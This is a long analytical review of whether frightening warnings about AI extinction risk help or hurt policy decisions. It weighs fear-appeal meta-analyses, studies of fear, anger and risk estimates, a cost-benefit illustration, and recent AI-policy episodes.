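# Do fear-based framings of AI risk improve or degrade policy decisions?

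## What counts as a fear-based framing and as a better decision

Researchers, campaigners and the heads of some artificial intelligence (AI) companies have warned that AI could kill vast numbers of people or leave humanity without control over its future. They want these warnings to change what governments and AI developers do. Some observers think slow institutions will not act without alarm, while others think alarm leads to panic, bad law or disbelief.

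The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that regards advanced AI as an extinction threat, bluntly advocates alarm. Its *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) argued that timid talk in Washington is useless at best and has probably done harm, because listeners can tell when a speaker is holding something back. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) took the opposite view that September, after Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It said the result was mass panic, "the most hostile setting for sound public policy". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported a separate complaint from a senior Democrat on a congressional committee, who said that people who bring extreme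 predictions usually damage their own credibility.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 had made a backlash inevitable and left the issue polarised and gridlocked. But he also said he wrote the essay to "jolt people awake".

### Frightening warnings and true ones

A fear-based framing presents AI in a way that emphasizes severe harm and is meant or likely to arouse fear. A fear appeal is narrower, because it must both describe a danger and recommend an action to avoid it. Health campaigners write fear appeals about vaccines and sunscreen, and most experiments on frightening messages test appeals of this kind. Many warnings about AI describe a danger without recommending an action, such as Coxon's much-repeated statement that the people building AI believe it could kill us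 all.

Fear can also discourage restraint. In an exchange that MIRI reproduced, an interviewer asked JD Vance, the US vice-president, whether the government could pause AI development if a system seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. This is a race framing, which emphasises the danger of falling behind a rival country or company. It can frighten people as much as talk of extinction does, but it favours the opposite policy.

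We can't judge whether a warning is true by how frightening it is. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at more than 10 percent. That figure is alarming however politely he states it, and its accuracy depends on evidence about AI systems. A reassuring estimate of one in a million would need the same kind of evidence. MIRI also distinguishes content from tone. It asks people to be courageous in what they say, and it accepts that an arrogant or overconfident tone can cause a backlash.

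A speaker's sincerity is no better as a guide. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders believe their own warnings and are not simply marketing, but points out that their belief gives nobody else a reason to share it. Doubts about their motives are not a reason to dismiss the warnings either. The digital rights group Fight for the Future, in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), distrusts almost everything the industry's leaders say, but still thinks the technology is dangerous and wants strict regulation quickly.

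### Persuading people and deciding well

Arguments about alarm tend to conflate four effects that a warning may have. It may draw attention, so that people talk about AI more. It may persuade people, changing what they believe or intend. It may lead to action, such as a vote in a legislature or a delay to a product. Or it may change decision quality, meaning how well a decision fits the evidence available at the time. A campaign can achieve any of the first three and still leave policy worse than before.

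Research on frightening messages mostly measures persuasion, and sometimes action. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants to see how fear appeals affect intentions and behaviour. They scored an effect as positive when people's intentions or behaviour shifted towards what the message recommended. That measure is sensible for a tetanus vaccine, but a message that frightened people into taking a worthless remedy would also score as positive.

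Even when a fear appeal persuades people, it may not change what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, with stronger effects on attitudes. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many got vaccinated.

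Health researchers can reasonably treat persuasion as a proxy for sound judgement because someone already knows what people ought to do. Brewer, whose account of the goals of risk communication appears in *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, distinguishes between sharing information, changing beliefs and changing behaviour, and holds that changing behaviour requires the communicator to know the best course of action. A regulator telling patients to stop taking an unsafe medicine meets that condition, as does an official ordering people out of a hurricane's path.

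Solender reported that in the days after Coxon's warning, members of Congress proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a pause on advanced AI together with a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and a new select committee. Fear may convince a legislator that something must be done, but it does not help much in choosing among these proposals.

An alternative standard is whether the audience understands the risk. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* describes a range from messages that aim only to inform, which are judged by this standard, to purely persuasive messages, which are judged by whether they change behaviour. According to *Risk Perception and Communication, Plugged‐In*, many practitioners and the officials who fund them still see their job as correcting or persuading the public, while researchers recommend dialogue. Understanding is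 closer to decision quality than compliance is, but a legislator can understand a risk and still vote for an ineffective bill.

### What makes a decision good

Good decision-makers start from accurate estimates of risk and weigh several options. They keep the burdens they impose in proportion to the danger, leave room to correct errors, and decide in time for the decision to matter.

Official guidance contains much the same list. The US National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) says a decision should fit the facts and the values of those responsible for it, be practical, which includes being timely, and allow for changes when new information arrives. For risks that science cannot yet measure well, the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) asks officials to compare the costs and benefits of acting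 with those of doing nothing, and to review their measures as the science improves. The Commission wrote that the right answer is sometimes not to act, and that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

These demands can conflict, most of all over speed. For *Tell It Like It Is*, Kelman, Sanders and colleagues (2014) interviewed 20 heads of US federal agencies, ten whom experts had nominated as outstanding and ten drawn at random. Both groups made similar use of "vigilant" decision-making, in which a leader invites dissent, examines the risks of the preferred option and is willing to change course, although the researchers had expected the outstanding group to use it more. The outstanding executives differed mainly in placing more value on decisiveness, and Kelman and colleagues concluded that "paralysis by analysis" may be at least as great a danger in government as too much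 agreement. Interviews with 20 people about their own conduct cannot establish that. But if the conclusion is right about ordinary government, alarm might improve a decision by speeding it up, even if it meant somewhat less deliberation.

Judging the quality of a decision does not settle disagreements about values. Two governments with the same evidence may accept different levels of risk because one cares more about economic growth, and both may decide well. For this reason, the European Commission treats the acceptable level of risk as a political judgement.

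A decision must also be judged by what people knew, or could reasonably have found out, when they made it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, showed how hard this is. They described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose doctor chose a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. Twenty students rated the doctor's decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the students had the same probabilities both times and knew they were to judge the thinking behind the decision.

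Outcomes provide some evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey allow that a bad result may be a clue that the decision-maker ignored information the judge cannot see, and that people can learn the true odds from a run of similar decisions. Neither helps much with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. There is no run of similar cases to learn from. If a government ignores a warning and nothing happens, the warning may have been wrong, or the government may have been lucky.

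### An illustrative example

Some made-up numbers show how the same alarm can help or harm. Suppose a government is considering a safety measure that costs C. Let p be the probability of the harm if the government does nothing, L the loss if the harm occurs, and r the share of the risk that the measure removes. The expected benefit of the measure is p × L × r, so it is worth taking when

p × L × r > C, which is the same as p > C / (L × r).

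With L = 1,000, r = 0.2 and C = 4, the threshold is 4 / 200, or 2%. In each case below, officials first estimate p at 1%, and a frightening warning raises their estimate to 5%.

| Case | p that the evidence supports | r of the measure they adopt | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm corrects an estimate that was too low | 5% | 0.2 | 10 | 4 |
| Alarm inflates an estimate that was right | 1% | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
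| Alarm corrects the estimate, but officials choose a symbolic measure | 5% | 0.02 | 1 | 4 |

Without the warning, the officials in the top row would have turned down a measure worth more than twice its cost. Those in the middle row spend 4 to gain 2. The two groups would look the same in a survey, since both went from 1% to 5% and then acted. The only difference is what the evidence supported before the warning.

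The officials in the bottom row end up with the right estimate but still lose, because their measure removes only 2% of the risk and is not worth taking unless p is above 20%. A non-binding declaration might be such a measure. So the effect of fear depends on the error people start with and the option they then choose.

Exaggerating a risk does not always lead to a worse decision. If the evidence supports a probability of 5% and a warning leads officials to believe it is 50%, they still make the right choice about the measure that costs 4. But if the same protection cost 90, they would wrongly adopt it, because it would be worth 100 at 50% but is worth only 10 at 5%.

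The formula is also harder to use when the possible loss is extinction. If L rises to 1,000,000, the threshold falls to 0.002% for the effective measure and 0.02% even for the symbolic one, so almost any measure passes. Officials then have to compare measures by their r and C, and an alarming account of the danger may contain no information about either. Amodei objects to the attitude that "No action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake" because in practice it leads to backlash. He adds that regulation often worsens the problem it was supposed to solve. In the example, r would then be negative, and a larger L would make the measure worse.

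### The evidence and its weak points

Health psychologists have run many experiments on frightening messages, but these mostly measure whether people follow advice that experts already know to be good. Some critics cited by Bigsby and Albarracín also doubt that fear appeals work outside the laboratory. Laboratory and survey studies of emotion are more relevant to judgement because they measure how fear affects risk estimates and choices. However, their participants usually decide alone, with little at stake and no advisers to challenge them. Research on organisations under threat examines real losses, but firms in crisis are also short of money and time, which makes the effects of fear hard to isolate.

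Historians and political scientists can study governments facing grave danger, if the records are good enough. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, looked for seven symptoms of poor decision-making in 19 crises that US presidents had faced, and found that crises with more symptoms tended to have worse outcomes. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, objected that their sources were incomplete even for the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the best documented of the 19.

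Experiments on AI messages test the relevant topic, and random assignment lets researchers attribute a change of opinion to the message. But a change in survey answers is weak evidence that laws will change. Lawmakers, officials and AI engineers make the decisions that matter, but few of them take part in research, and those who do may describe themselves as more careful and open-minded than they are.

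The remaining evidence is the record of the AI campaigns themselves, which is hard to interpret because nobody can rerun events with a calmer or louder warning. California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, passed the legislature before the governor vetoed it. Nate Soares, who wrote the MIRI essay, had urged its drafters to be more explicit about extinction, and he took the veto as a sign that the bill had been too timid for anyone to believe in the danger. One of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares conceded that the events fit both explanations.

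## Health-psychology experiments on frightening messages

Psychologists can directly compare frightening warnings with milder ones, at least on health topics such as sunscreen and condom use. They show a frightening message to one randomly chosen group and a milder message or none to another, then compare what the two groups think, intend or do. Researchers have run these experiments since the 1950s, mostly to help health campaigners.

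### Why fear might work, and why it might not

Early campaigners assumed that the more they frightened people, the more likely people were to follow their advice. In 1953 Irving Janis (later a co-author of the study of presidential crises) and Seymour Feshbach gave reasons to doubt this. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they identified three defensive reactions to messages that make people anxious. Some people stop paying attention, some turn on the speaker and reject the arguments, and others lessen the message's effect by forgetting it, losing interest or deciding that the danger is not so serious. Psychologists now call it defensive avoidance when people reduce their fear by ignoring, denying or dismissing a message instead of acting on the danger.

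Janis and others later predicted that persuasion follows an inverted U as fear increases. A little fear gives people little reason to act, and a moderate amount gives them more. Beyond some point, people defend themselves against the message and it persuades them less. If that is right, a warning about extinction might persuade fewer people than a warning about AI-assisted fraud, however good the evidence for each.

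Higbee reviewed the research from 1953 to 1968 and found little support for this prediction, according to *Threat appeals in health communication*. Strong threats worked better than weak ones, provided they came with specific advice that was easy to follow.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, ran a stricter test. One team's "moderate" fear may be another's "low", so they used only studies that had compared at least three levels of fear. They compared the effects of high and moderate fear using d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Across 21 samples, the average d was −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). Extra fear neither helped nor hurt on average, and the researchers suggested that its effect may level off. But the 21 results ranged from −2.58 to 1.06, which is far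 too scattered for the average to be reliable.

The inverted U may also hold within a single person. Bigsby and Albarracín cite two later papers, from 2016 and 2017, which found that persuasion rises and then falls as fear increases in the same individual. Comparisons between groups, which make up nearly all of this research, cannot detect a pattern within one person.

Rogers shifted attention from how much fear a message causes to what people conclude from it. His protection motivation theory, published in 1975 and revised in 1983, concerns four beliefs. Two are about the threat: how severe it is and how likely it is to affect oneself. The other two are about the remedy. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would reduce the danger, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. A man who thinks tetanus is deadly and that his dirty wound puts him at risk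 will want protection, but he will get vaccinated only if he also believes that the vaccine works and that he can get to a clinic.

Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, put fear back into this account. She combined Rogers's beliefs with an older distinction of Leventhal's between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. The model runs in steps, which *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* illustrates with drivers who use their phones:

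1. The driver judges the threat. If a crash seems unlikely or minor, the message has little effect.
2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and judges efficacy. Would putting the phone away keep her safe, and could she do it?
3. If efficacy outweighs the threat, she controls the danger by putting the phone away.
4. If the threat outweighs efficacy, she controls the fear instead, perhaps by telling herself that she can text and drive safely.

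The same message can therefore make one person act and another avoid it. When a message doesn't mention efficacy, people rely on their experience and existing beliefs.

The prediction about messages that lack efficacy information has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that such messages persuade less than messages that include it. The strong version is that they backfire, leaving people less likely to take the recommended action than if they had seen no message. Which version is right partly determines whether AI campaigners who describe a danger without a remedy are wasting an opportunity or doing damage.

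### What the pooled experiments found

The largest meta-analysis (an average of results from many studies) on this subject is by Tannenbaum and colleagues, who searched for experiments up to February 2015 and kept 248 samples with 27,372 people. They scored each sample by how far the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions or behaviour in the direction it recommended, and averaged these when a sample had more than one. The overall effect was d = 0.29 (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Albarracín, one of the researchers, called the change "significant though small" in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015).

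Efficacy information roughly doubled the effect. Bigsby and Albarracín later separated the two parts of this information in the 158 comparisons described earlier. They counted a message as having positive response-efficacy information if it explicitly linked the recommended action to success. For example, one version of an HIV message told readers that condoms can prevent infection, while another warned that infection is possible even with a condom. Fear appeals with positive response-efficacy information had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those with no response-efficacy information.

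Self-efficacy information seemed to make no difference, with averages of 0.29 when it was present and 0.31 when it was absent. This is surprising because Rogers and Witte expected people to need both beliefs. But two-thirds of the comparisons contained no self-efficacy information, and only one of the 84 papers had varied it separately from response efficacy. The self-efficacy statements may also have been weaker. Bigsby and Albarracín advise campaigners always to include positive response-efficacy information. Their data support this advice better than they support leaving self-efficacy information out.

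They also looked at 19 comparisons in which every participant saw a strong fear appeal and only the efficacy information differed. Adding efficacy information to these messages raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79, more than twice the average effect of the fear appeals. The comparisons covered only 2,166 people, but the result suggests that a campaigner with a frightening message would gain more by making the remedy credible than by making the message more frightening.

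Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) used much stricter inclusion criteria in *Threatening communication*. They included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently, with different participants seeing each of the four combinations of high or low threat and high or low efficacy. Only six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). They concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only after pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

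| Meta-analysis | Evidence pooled | Outcomes | Average effect of a frightening message (d) | Role of efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies | Behaviour | 0.11, not distinguishable from zero | 0.31 when efficacy was high; no effect when it was low |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.29 | 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
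| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | Intentions and behaviour | 0.31 | 0.35 with positive response-efficacy information, 0.18 with none |

The averages of 0.29 and 0.31 rest largely on the same experiments, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be. Bigsby and Albarracín started from Tannenbaum's list of studies, reused 54% of her sample and added only 15 new comparisons.

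A newer review of vaccination messages, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, is less encouraging. Of the 38 studies that measured intentions, 18 found that fear appeals significantly raised them, and four found a negligible or negative effect. In one of those four, Chinese adults who saw frightening posters about COVID-19 were less willing to get vaccinated than those who saw posters without the fear appeal. But the reviewers counted significant results rather than pooling effect sizes. A small study can easily miss an effect of 0.3, and the smallest in the review had 75 participants.

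Many of the vaccination studies compared a message about the harm of refusing a vaccine with a message about the benefits of having it. According to *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?*, a meta-analysis of 93 studies of disease prevention found that messages about benefits were more persuasive. This is evidence for preferring a hopeful message where one is available. It doesn't show that fear appeals fail, because a frightening message can be less persuasive than a hopeful one and still work better than no message.

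### Do frightening messages backfire?

Tannenbaum and colleagues reported finding no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. Messages without efficacy statements still had a positive average effect, which favours the weak version of the prediction. Peters, Kok and other colleagues disagreed. They wrote in 2018 that frightening messages do nothing, or may backfire, unless people have high efficacy. According to Malouff's reply, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, they argued that no convincing experiment shows that fear appeals change behaviour when self-efficacy is low, and that smokers, the target of many frightening campaigns, have little confidence that they can quit.

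Part of the disagreement comes from which outcomes each side counts. People can say they intend to quit smoking without quitting. Tannenbaum and colleagues also analysed attitudes, intentions and behaviour separately and considered the results consistent, but the evidence on behaviour is sometimes thin. Messages that stressed the severity of a danger but not the reader's personal risk clearly improved attitudes and intentions. For behaviour, the confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.42, so they may have had no effect. Messages that stressed both severity and personal risk changed behaviour, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.63.

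The two sides also mean different things by low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues checked whether a message contained an efficacy statement, whereas the strong version of the prediction is about people who believe that nothing will help. Most people who read a measles leaflet already think the vaccine works, so their perceived efficacy is high even if the leaflet leaves that information out. The average effect of 0.21 for messages without efficacy statements is therefore weak evidence about people who believe that nothing will help.

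Bigsby and Albarracín came closer to testing for a backfire, because they separated messages that left out efficacy from messages that undermined it. Fear appeals that cast doubt on the remedy had a positive average effect of 0.23 across 17 comparisons. Those that told people the action was difficult had an average effect of 0.09 across ten comparisons, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.23. Neither result suggests a backfire, but Bigsby and Albarracín call for more research before drawing conclusions from so few studies. They note that few researchers test such messages because many think it unethical to lower people's confidence.

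A slightly positive average effect can also hide people who react badly to a frightening message. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals produced the most behaviour change when paired with high-efficacy messages, and the most defensive responses when paired with low-efficacy messages. Defensive responses might not matter much to a vaccination campaign, which gains from every extra person it persuades, but they matter more in a legislature, where members who stop listening can block a bill.

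Tannenbaum and colleagues compared several kinds of message and found a negative average effect only for those that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning. The average was −0.11, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.18, so it could easily be due to chance. AI engineers who hear that their life's work could kill everyone might be in a similar position, but 18 samples about other subjects are weak evidence for that.

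The evidence as a whole suggests that frightening messages usually persuade a little, and less when people doubt the remedy. They seem unlikely to backfire in general, but they could still backfire among people who see no way out, and few experiments have tested for this.

### How far the results apply to AI policy

In these averages, any movement towards a message's advice, including resolving to follow it, counts as a success, even if the danger is invented. Tannenbaum's coding rules allowed for samples in which researchers warned people about "a fictitious or not well-known disease", and researchers in one of the experiments told people that drinking coffee would probably give them fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition.

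Efficacy information has the same limitation. A confident claim that a remedy works makes people more likely to adopt it, presumably whether or not the claim is true. In the earlier worked example, an efficacy statement would change officials' estimate of r, but the value of the measure depends on the true r. A campaigner who follows Bigsby and Albarracín's advice and promises that a particular AI bill would prevent catastrophe will probably win more support for it, but if the bill is useless, the promise makes the decision worse.

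It is also unclear how much of the persuasion came from fear. Only 71 of Tannenbaum's 248 studies measured whether people felt afraid. In those 71, the frightening messages raised reported fear by one standard deviation (d = 1.00) but moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30. Research on road safety suggests a similar gap between frightening people and persuading them. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, found a correlation of 0.64 between seeing a threatening message and feeling fear, but the average effect on persuasion in Tannenbaum's 27 driving-safety samples was only 0.11, which is not distinguishable from zero.

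Some of the persuasion may have come from other emotions, such as anger or disgust, or from the information in the messages. When a study offered a choice of comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues preferred one that had received no message. People who read a frightening leaflet about skin cancer also learn about skin cancer, and they might have responded just as well to a dull leaflet with the same facts. It is therefore unclear whether a calm account of the evidence on AI risk would be as persuasive as an alarming one. Experiments on AI messages can test this more directly.

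The biggest obstacle to applying this research to AI is that health messages usually recommend something one person can finish. A patient can get a tetanus jab in an afternoon. A citizen who reads that AI may kill everyone can write to a senator, but has little reason to think the letter will reduce the danger. Even a senator has only one vote in a hundred, and a law that binds American companies does not bind Chinese ones. In his reply about a pause, Vance doubted what Witte calls response efficacy, because he thought China might carry on regardless. A more frightening extinction warning would not have addressed that doubt.

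Witte's model predicts that people in this position will manage their fear. Politicians might do this by deciding that the person who gave the warning is a crank, or by supporting a symbolic measure because it relieves the worry. These are extrapolations from a theory about individuals and their health. Legislators also have more power than the average reader of a health leaflet, and those who proposed a kill switch or a pause within days of Coxon's warning plainly believed they could do something.

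Political loyalties may change how people respond to a proposed remedy. *What motivates people to defend science*, which applied Witte's model to supporters of the 2017 March for Science, cites a study of climate action in which believing that a response would work (response efficacy) was associated with less fear among liberals and moderates but more fear among conservatives. A conservative who dislikes climate regulation may find a workable climate policy alarming. Evidence that an AI bill would work might likewise reassure one party and worry the other.

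The experiments on subjects closest to public policy are inconclusive. About 80% of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons concerned health. Their 11 comparisons on environmental and social concerns had an average effect of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect for the environment and society, 0.24, but the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.45. Their analysis counted attitudes as well as intentions and behaviour, which may explain some of the gap. If so, frightening messages about shared problems would be better at changing people's opinions than at getting them to act, but there are too few samples to show this.

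The experiments also differ from policymaking in their participants and timescale. In 145 of Tannenbaum's 248 samples, the participants were university students. For about four-fifths of the samples with known timing, researchers measured the outcome on the day people saw the message. They measured it more than two weeks later for only 27 samples. A bill can take a year to pass, with lobbyists arguing against it throughout. Tannenbaum and colleagues also could not test whether the source of a message matters, because most studies did not describe it in enough detail. They suspected that a fear appeal from a respected public body may work better than one from a company with something to gain. Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who run or have worked for AI companies.

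Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended something people do once (effect size 0.43) as when they recommended something people must keep doing (0.21). Tannenbaum and colleagues caution that experiments on one-off actions may differ from the others in unknown ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the pattern carries over to governments, alarm would do more to get legislators to vote for an AI bill, which is a single act, than to sustain the work of paying for inspectors, enforcing the rules and correcting them as AI changes.

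## Laboratory and survey studies of how fear changes judgement

Fear may change how an official judges a danger even if she never adopts the remedy a campaigner recommends. Psychologists and political scientists study such changes by making people afraid, angry or anxious, then asking them to estimate a risk, say how much they would pay to avoid it or choose what to read.

### Fear, anger and estimates of risk

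Lerner and Keltner argued in 2000 that fear and anger affect risk estimates in opposite ways, whereas many older theories of mood predicted that any unpleasant feeling makes people more pessimistic. People feel afraid when they are unsure what will happen and think they can't control it, and angry when they are sure what happened and think they can do something about it. On this account, people tend to carry these judgements over to the next event, so a frightened person expects the worst and an angry one expects to cope. Lerner said in a radio report carried by WVXU (2015) that angry people feel "they themselves will prevail or they will be the exception".

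The pair's experiments in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) fitted the theory. Fearful people made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and riskier choices. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's.

In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) tested the theory on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes the procedure. Participants answered questions at home through internet-connected televisions, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to a fear, anger or sadness group. The fear group wrote about what frightened them most about the attacks,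 in enough detail that a reader might feel afraid too, and then saw a picture and heard a recording that warned of anthrax and bioterrorism. The anger group wrote about what angered them and saw people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks. The sadness group saw a pregnant widow mourning her husband.

Everyone then estimated, from 0 to 100%, how likely eight events were to happen to them in the next 12 months. Five were related to terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack or taking antibiotics for anthrax. The other three were catching flu, being the victim of a violent crime other than terrorism, and dying from any cause.

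The fear group gave higher risk estimates than the anger group and planned more precautions. *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (Carpenter, 2003) reported that fear also made people more pessimistic about being hurt or dying from causes unrelated to terrorism. The anthrax recording contained no information about those causes, so the facts in it can't fully explain its effect. Anger also led to more support for deporting foreigners with invalid visas, while fear led to more support for a conciliatory foreign policy.

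Both groups were probably far too pessimistic. According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), people put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. The September 11 attacks injured or killed thousands of people in a country of about 285 million, so even a similar attack every month for a year would have directly harmed well under 1% of the population. The angry participants' estimates were closer to the truth, though they had no better evidence. If Americans had been underestimating the risk, the frightened participants would have been closer.

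The experiment had no emotionally neutral group. Small, Lerner and Fischhoff (2006), who used the same sample in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, explained that nobody could have evoked neutral feelings about the attacks. We therefore know that fear and anger had different effects, but not whether fear raised the estimates, anger lowered them, or both. The differences in emotion were also modest. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average anger rating was 5.40 in the anger group and 4.82 in the sadness group.

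Mandel and Vartanian (2010), in *Bush v. Bin Laden*, added a neutral group. They showed 120 students in Toronto a frightening scene from *The Silence of the Lambs*, a scene from *My Bodyguard* chosen to cause anger, or abstract shapes. Average fear on a similar scale was 4.60 after the frightening scene and 0.79 after the shapes. The students then rated the threat that either Osama bin Laden or George W. Bush posed to security and to people's rights, and the clips made no difference to their ratings.

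With 120 students spread over six groups, the study could easily have missed a small effect. The film was also unrelated to the threat the students were judging, whereas a warning about AI concerns the risk being judged. But an Israeli study with a relevant film reached a similar result. *Recalled emotions and risk judgments* reported that a short video about the 2006 war with Lebanon strongly affected people's recalled emotions but not their risk judgements.

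Attempts to repeat the original work have had mixed results. Lerner's team induced fear and anger again in part of the national sample a year later, and Mandel and Vartanian report that the difference in risk estimates reappeared. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of the four 2001 studies with 780 Americans. They confirmed the predictions about general optimism and about positive and ambiguous events, but not those about negative events or risky choices. An AI catastrophe would be a negative event, although its likelihood is ambiguous. Lu and colleagues measured how fearful or angry people usually are and left out the one study that had induced emotion, so their replication did not test whether a frightening message changes anyone's estimate. A meta-analysis of 28 experiments that did induce emotions, *The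 influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022), found effects only partly in line with Lerner and Keltner's theory.

Fear probably raises risk estimates somewhat, but nobody can say how much a particular warning will raise them. The effect may depend on whom the speaker blames. A speech accusing AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives could make listeners angry as well as afraid. If Lerner and Keltner are right, the angrier listeners might think a catastrophe less likely but be more eager to punish the companies.

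### Ignoring the odds

Fear can also change how much attention people pay to a probability, regardless of how high they think it is. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argued in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered assessment of it. Someone may accept that a plane crash is extremely unlikely and still be terrified of flying.

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an unpleasant prospect and say how much they would pay to avoid it. For some the prospect was losing $20, and for others it was a painful but harmless electric shock. Each person considered either a 1% or a 99% chance. The median answers were:

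| Prospect | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose from 1% to 99%, people were willing to pay 18 times as much to avoid the cash loss, but only about 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock. If $10 is a reasonable price for escaping an almost certain shock, then escaping a 1% chance of one is worth about ten cents, but the typical answer was about $7, or 70 times as much.

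*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes an experiment on cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water. When the researchers described the cancer vividly, people were willing to pay no more to eliminate a risk that was ten times larger. Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls this "probability neglect".

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued from such results that if voters react to how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is, they will demand strict rules against unlikely dangers, and elected officials will supply them. He therefore wanted institutions that could restrain policies based on groundless fears. He also thought governments could use the same psychology to draw attention to serious risks that people overlook. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he wrote that people are more likely to protect themselves when someone focuses their attention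 on the worst case.

The experiments don't show that frightened people always ignore probability. Participants were pricing imaginary events, and each saw only one probability, so they had nothing to compare it with. Someone who had to price a 1% and a 99% chance of a shock side by side would probably notice the difference. Political psychologists have also argued, contrary to Sunstein, that fear makes people more responsive to risk, while anger makes them less so. *Revisiting the Emotion–Risk Interaction* describes this as a key claim in research on emotion. Its five experiments, with 4,559 participants, confirmed that people are less willing to support a war when the risk of casualties is higher, so people can evidently take account of the size of a risk even when the subject is death.

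If probability neglect occurs with AI, it could affect the choice of remedy more than the decision to act, since almost any measure passes the earlier cost-benefit test when extinction is at stake. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and one bill would cut it to 9% and another to 2%. The second bill reduces the risk eight times as much, but catastrophe remains possible under both. A legislator who thinks only about the outcome may see little difference between them, and may prefer a third bill whose sponsors promise to eliminate the danger, even if the promise is false.

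Rottenstreich and Hsee's theory predicts this preference. They argued that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people are especially sensitive to the step from impossible to possible and less sensitive to changes between intermediate probabilities. That would lead them to overvalue eliminating a risk and undervalue reducing it. No one has shown that legislators treat AI bills this way, but advocates could guard against this bias by stating how much of the risk each measure would remove.

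### What anxious people read

Some political scientists expect anxiety to improve judgement. According to affective intelligence theory, which Marcus, Neuman and MacKuen set out in 2000, people usually rely on political habits, such as party loyalty, which save effort and work well enough while things seem normal. Anxiety signals that something has changed, so people stop relying on habit, look for information and think again. Funck and Lau, in *A Meta‐Analytic Assessment of the Effects of Emotions on Political Information Search*, describe this as the main theory that modern political psychologists use to study emotion. On this theory, an alarming speech about AI could prompt a legislator to look past her party's usual line on regulation and read the evidence.

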